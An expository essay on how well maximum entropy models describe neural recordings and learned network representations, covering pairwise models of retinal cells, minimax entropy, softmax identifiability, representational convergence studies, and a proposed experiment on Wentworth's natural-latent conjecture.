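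In a fair test, we fix the constraints first, fit the multipliers to part of the data, and then predict features of the remaining data that the constraints don't determine. If a die averages 4.5, we can test the maxent model by its prediction that 34.7 per cent of rolls will be sixes, but not by its average, which was fitted to the data. The model should also predict better than its rivals. *Minimum and maximum entropy distributions for binary systems with known means* (2012) warns that if the constraints are tight enough, every distribution that meets them will resemble the data, so a good fit is no special evidence for maximum entropy. For example, if a die averages 5.9, the chance of a six must lie between 0.9 and 0.98 whatever rule we use to choose the distribution.

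### Pairs of cells in the retina

*Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (Schneidman, Berry and colleagues, 2006) describes recordings of 40 cells in a salamander's retina as it responded to films of natural scenes. The researchers divided time into 20-millisecond windows and noted whether each cell fired in each window. Although most pairs of cells were only weakly correlated, ten of the 40 cells fired in the same window several times a minute. If the cells had been independent, this would have happened about once every three weeks.

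The researchers then examined 250 groups of ten cells. A group has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of firing and silence, so a complete description needs 1,023 numbers. A pairwise maxent model uses only 55, one for each cell's firing rate and one for each pair's correlation:

P(σ) = (1/Z) · exp( Σ hᵢσᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ )

Here σᵢ is +1 if cell i fires and −1 if it is silent, the second sum covers each pair once, and the h and J are the multipliers.

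They measured the pairwise model's success by how much of the multi-information it captured. Multi-information is the amount by which the group's true entropy falls below the entropy of independent cells with the same firing rates, and it includes correlations of every kind. The model captured about 90 per cent of it in the retina and over 95 per cent in groups of ten neurons from a cultured cortical network.

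A pairwise model can fail completely. Suppose three cells each fire half the time, and the third fires exactly when one of the other two does but not both. Any two of the cells are independent, so a pairwise model treats all three as independent and misses all of their multi-information, which is one bit. The retina could have contained many such arrangements, but the 90 per cent figure shows that they contributed little in these groups.

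The model also outperformed a plausible alternative, in which the cells respond independently to the film and are correlated only because they share that stimulus. Although the alternative has about 10,000 parameters, it captured less of the multi-information in 232 of the 250 groups.

### From ten cells to a hundred

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, proved that success in small groups says very little about large ones. Let r be the average chance that a cell fires in one window. As long as the number of cells N is well below 1/r, the share of the multi-information that a pairwise model misses is approximately

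c · (N − 2) · r

where c depends on the correlations among pairs and triplets of cells but not on N. The share is therefore small and grows in a straight line whatever the true distribution is.

Pairwise maximum entropy models fit small groups of cells well because the cells seldom fire together. Schneidman's groups of ten averaged about 0.35 spikes per window. If the cells were independent, three or more would fire together in only about half a per cent of windows. A model that matches the single cells and the pairs therefore has few other events to get wrong. The quality of the fit can change when the group reaches about 1/r cells, where r is the average number of spikes per cell per window. For these recordings, that is roughly 29 cells. Shorter windows make r smaller and improve the fit, but activity in neighbouring windows then becomes strongly correlated, and the model doesn't include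 those correlations.

The theorem shows that researchers have to record large populations to find out whether pairwise models fail in them. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2013), in *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons*, did this with up to 120 cells from a salamander's retina. They showed a 19-second film 297 times, fitted the model to a random 90 per cent of the showings and tested it on the rest. The test data were as probable under the model as the data it was fitted to, so its thousands of multipliers were not merely fitting noise.

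With 40 cells, the pairwise model began to mispredict how often many cells fire together. With 100 cells, its predicted probability that every cell would be silent was wrong by nearly a factor of three. Tkačik and colleagues therefore added the probability of each possible number of simultaneous spikes as a constraint. This added only about 100 parameters to the existing 5,050.

Adding a constraint after a failure is reasonable only if the new model is then tested on something it wasn't fitted to match. This model was tested on the correlations within the 161,700 possible triplets of cells, none of which had been used to fit it. Its average error was about half that of the pairwise model, which is good evidence that the added constraint captured something real. But the new term in the exponent depends on the total number of cells firing, so it isn't the kind of sum of local terms that Wentworth's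 conjecture requires.

In *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons*, Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues (2025) built a maximum entropy model that fixed only the mean and variance of a population's total activity. With so few constraints, the model predicted that the whole network would switch back and forth between near silence and high activity, which the recordings do not show. Shalizi described the same problem in random graphs, where a distribution can match an average by alternating between two extremes. Constraining 30 randomly weighted sums of the cells' activity avoided the switching, but the predictions were then almost the same as for independent cells. The researchers got an accurate model of more than 1,000 mouse neurons by constraining the full distribution of selected sums, rather than just the mean and variance.

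### Choosing constraints by lowering the maximum

Di Carlo's results leave open how to choose constraints in a system with no obvious equivalent of energy. The minimax entropy method starts from a list of candidate constraints, finds the maximum entropy distribution for each allowed set of them, and selects the set whose distribution has the lowest entropy.

Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax entropy*, explain why this works. Write P_F for the maxent model with constraint functions F, and H for entropy. If the constraints use the true expected values, then

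D(P_true ‖ P_F) = H(P_F) − H(P_true)

This holds because a maxent model has the same expected log loss under every distribution that meets its constraints, as in the argument from caution. The true entropy, H(P_true), does not depend on F, so the model with the lowest entropy is the closest to the truth, even if nobody knows H(P_true).

Their example has three variables, each +1 or −1, with probabilities proportional to exp(3x₁x₂ − 2x₂x₃ + x₁x₃). With no constraints, the entropy is 3 bits. Constraining the average of x₁x₂ lowers it to 2.12 bits, while constraining x₂x₃ alone gives 2.52 and x₁x₃ alone gives 2.57. The method picks x₁x₂ because it lowers the entropy most. Adding x₂x₃ brings the entropy down to 1.640 bits. The true value is 1.637, so adding the third correlation would lower the entropy by only about 0.003 bits.

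The method can also choose between the two earlier descriptions of wealth, one constraining the mean and the other the geometric mean. If both averages are exact, the true distribution is closer to the power law than to the exponential by about 0.6 bits, though it may still be far from both. The method can only select functions that someone has listed. Adding a constraint never raises the entropy, so users need to limit the number of constraints or check them on new data. Carcamo and colleagues add that some systems may have no useful short description.

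Searching every combination of constraints is usually impossible. Lynn and colleagues made the search manageable by allowing only correlations that link the neurons into a tree, a network without loops. In a tree, each link lowers the entropy by exactly the mutual information between the two neurons it joins, so a standard algorithm quickly finds the best tree. They applied this method to 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation.

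The best tree used about 0.1 per cent of the pairwise correlations and lowered the entropy by 26.2 bits, which is 14.4 per cent of the entropy of independent neurons. A random tree lowered it by less than a fiftieth as much. If the neurons were independent, 50 or more would almost never be active at once. The best tree correctly predicted that such events are about 100 times as common as independence implies, although it had not been fitted to them.

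Carcamo and Lynn (2024), in *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops*, extended the method to certain networks with loops and applied it to 45 recordings of about 10,000 neurons each in the mouse visual system. Their models used about 0.04 per cent of the correlations and had 10.9 per cent less entropy than a model of independent neurons, compared with 0.5 per cent less for random networks of the same kind. These percentages aren't comparable with the 90 per cent for groups of ten retinal cells, which is a share of the multi-information. Nobody can measure the multi-information for thousands of neurons, because it depends on the true entropy.

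*Quantifying the compressibility of the human brain* (Weaver, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2025) analysed scans of 99 adults, with each brain divided into 100 regions. Of the 4,950 correlations between regions, the best 1.4 per cent gave half the entropy reduction that all of them would give, and the best 9 per cent gave nine tenths. The best correlations weren't always the strongest. If region 1 is strongly correlated with regions 2 and 3, the model can already predict that 2 and 3 are correlated, so adding a weaker correlation with a fourth region reduces the entropy more than adding the one between 2 and 3. This is convincing evidence that most of the correlations are redundant. But the percentages are measured against a bell-curve model with all the correlations, so they don't test whether brain activity follows a bell curve.

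The recordings show that a short list of functions can describe a complicated living system surprisingly well. Wentworth's conjecture concerns how a distribution changes with a high-level variable while the functions stay the same. The recordings don't test this directly, because each fit describes a single distribution, averaged over everything the animal saw or did. Carcamo and Lynn come closest to testing it. They found considerable overlap between the interactions in their models of spontaneous activity and of activity during visual stimulation, as we would expect if the same functions were useful in both conditions.

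### The exponential form in a network's output

It would be easy to find the exponential form in a language model and take it as support for the conjecture. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, describe a large class of networks, including the GPT models and most image classifiers, whose output probabilities are

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

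The input x might be some text and y the next token. The network turns x into a vector f(x), stores a vector g(y) for each possible answer, and scores each answer by the dot product of the two. The softmax then exponentiates these scores and scales them to sum to one. For a fixed network, the resulting distributions over y form an exponential family, with g as the list of functions and f(x) as the multipliers.

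Engineers build this exponential family form into the network, so it is present before training and would remain if the training data were random. Its presence is therefore almost no evidence about the world. A model's accuracy can be slightly better evidence. GPT-2 assigns probabilities to about 50,000 tokens, using vectors with a thousand or so components. If a network of that kind predicted text almost perfectly, the true probabilities of the next token would have to be close to an exponential family with a thousand or so functions. That result would still concern one token at a time, not the atoms of a gear given its speed.

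The same formula has a consequence for shared concepts, however. Roeder and colleagues proved that if two networks of this kind give the same probabilities for every input and answer, their representations are the same up to a linear transformation. The proof compares two answers, a and b. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities removes the denominator, so for networks with vectors f, g and f′, g′,

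(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x)

If the vectors have M components, M suitable pairs of answers give M such equations, which we can solve to get f(x) = A f′(x) for a fixed matrix A. This requires at least M + 1 possible answers, with vectors that differ in enough directions. Language models meet this condition because they have far more tokens than their vectors have components.

Such results are called identifiability theorems. Their guarantee concerns the last layer before the output and holds only up to an unknown linear transformation. So, like the theorem about natural latents, they give no reason to prefer a gear's speed and temperature to weighted mixtures of the two.

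The guarantee also requires the two networks to agree exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that near agreement isn't enough if we measure it by relative entropy. Suppose two classifiers are almost certain that a picture shows a cat. One gives "dog" a probability of one in a million and "truck" one in a billion, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The relative entropy between these outputs is only about 0.00001 bits. But the first network may place cats near dogs and the second near trucks, and there may be no linear transformation that maps one arrangement onto the other.

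Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. Some networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, performed about equally well but had quite different representations. They also defined a stricter measure of distance between distributions, which gives weight to unlikely answers, and proved that models whose distributions are close by this measure have similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. These theorems therefore bear on shared concepts under demanding conditions, but they can't support the maxent form because they assume it.

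### Do different networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even across different kinds of data. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the reasoning is that images and texts are both projections of the same world, so a good model of either has to capture some of the same structure. Huh and colleagues reported that more capable vision and language models resembled each other more closely.

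Later work found that network size alone can raise the similarity scores. If two networks have more units than there are test images, for instance, some linear transformation will usually match one to the other perfectly, even if both contain random numbers. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained after shuffling how the inputs are paired. Most of the convergence in overall structure then disappeared. The networks still tended to have the same inputs as close neighbours, but not the same distances between them.

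*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) disputes part of this. It finds that, after calibration, the relations between inputs are still similar in vision and language models well beyond close neighbours, and that this similarity generally increases with the models' capacity. It also finds that the similarity is much weaker when the measure requires exact distances to match. Both analyses therefore show exact distances converging poorly, but they differ on how far the shared structure extends.

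*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and reports that networks with random, untrained parameters were more similar to one another than trained ones were. The similarity among the trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. A raw similarity score is therefore poor evidence that training has taught two networks the same concepts, and studies of convergence need to compare trained networks with untrained ones. Training may still contribute to convergence, since trained networks may resemble each other in different respects from untrained ones.

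*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that even if models learning from similar data converge on the same statistical model of that data, this doesn't establish that they have found a single underlying reality. Wentworth's hypothesis needs only the shared statistical model, provided that different learners would encounter similar data.

This research provides evidence that networks partly converge on shared concepts, mainly in how they arrange their inputs relative to one another. It doesn't test the maxent form, because a similarity score compares two sets of points without measuring how the low-level details of the world are distributed once we know the value of a concept.

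### Belief states and a planted variable

Similarity scores don't show what the shared structure represents. Experiments on belief states avoid this problem by using data whose hidden structure the researchers know. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random from step to step and determines the probabilities of the next token. An ideal Bayesian reader would update the probability of each possible state after every token. Shai and colleagues found that they could compute these probabilities from the transformers' activations with a linear formula.

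Those sequences were artificial. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (August 2026), Jerpelea hid a variable in ordinary-looking prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while the experimenter pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The directions formed a ring, and at each step the active direction stayed the same with probability .95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. A smaller transformer then learned from the text alone.

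A linear formula applied to the small model's activations explained 49 per cent of the variation in the ideal reader's probabilities. It identified the active direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for the ideal reader and 12.5 per cent for random guessing. Much of this success didn't depend on the ring, since a control model trained on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven states scored 41 per cent on the first measure and 52 per cent on the second.

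The arrangement of the states inside the model separated the two more clearly. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, using only text before the first change of state so that traces of a neighbouring state couldn't create a false ring. Eight states can form a ring in 2,520 orders. The true order fitted the averages better than any other, while in the control model it ranked near the middle. This is strong evidence that the way a hidden variable changes over time can shape how a network represents it. But the study covers one kind of ring and one writing model, and Jerpelea didn't alter the ring inside the small model to test whether the model's predictions depend on it.

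The result is somewhat relevant to shared concepts. It shows that a network can recover a variable that nobody labelled, which different learners would need to do to converge on it, but it doesn't compare several learners trained on the same text. The planted variable also fails the redundancy condition for a natural latent, because even the ideal reader often can't identify it from all the text so far.

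Belief states don't test the maxent form either, because they are probabilities of the hidden variable given the text, while the conjecture is about the distribution of low-level details given the hidden variable. Measuring that distribution here would not help much. The hidden variable has only eight values, so the distribution always fits an exponential family with seven functions, as long as every value allows the same texts.

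### An experiment on the maxent form

A useful test needs a high-level variable with many values, and far fewer functions than values. Suppose a researcher builds a system containing a quantity with 40 levels, and records ten yes-or-no variables many times at each level. The researcher limits the number of functions in advance, say to three, and requires each function to be a sum of terms that each involve either one variable or a pair that influence each other directly.

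The researcher chooses the three functions and the base measure using 30 of the levels, perhaps with the minimax method. For each of the other ten levels, the researcher fits the three multipliers to half of the data and tests the predictions on the other half. A mixture of four fixed distributions is a fair comparison because it also has three adjustable numbers at each level. The exponential family passes the test if its log loss is lower than the mixture's and close to that of a full table of pattern frequencies.

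The researcher should first try the procedure on two artificial systems with known answers, such as a set of magnets at different temperatures, which has the exponential form, and a mixture, which doesn't. The levels must also cover a wide range, because over a narrow range a few functions can approximate almost any smooth family, as five did for the Cauchy distribution.

The researcher would then test the conjecture about learned concepts by replacing the planted quantity with one that several independently trained networks represent, such as the speed of a gear in a simulated gearbox. The low-level data must come from the gearbox itself, because the networks' softmax outputs would have the exponential form whether or not the gearbox data did.
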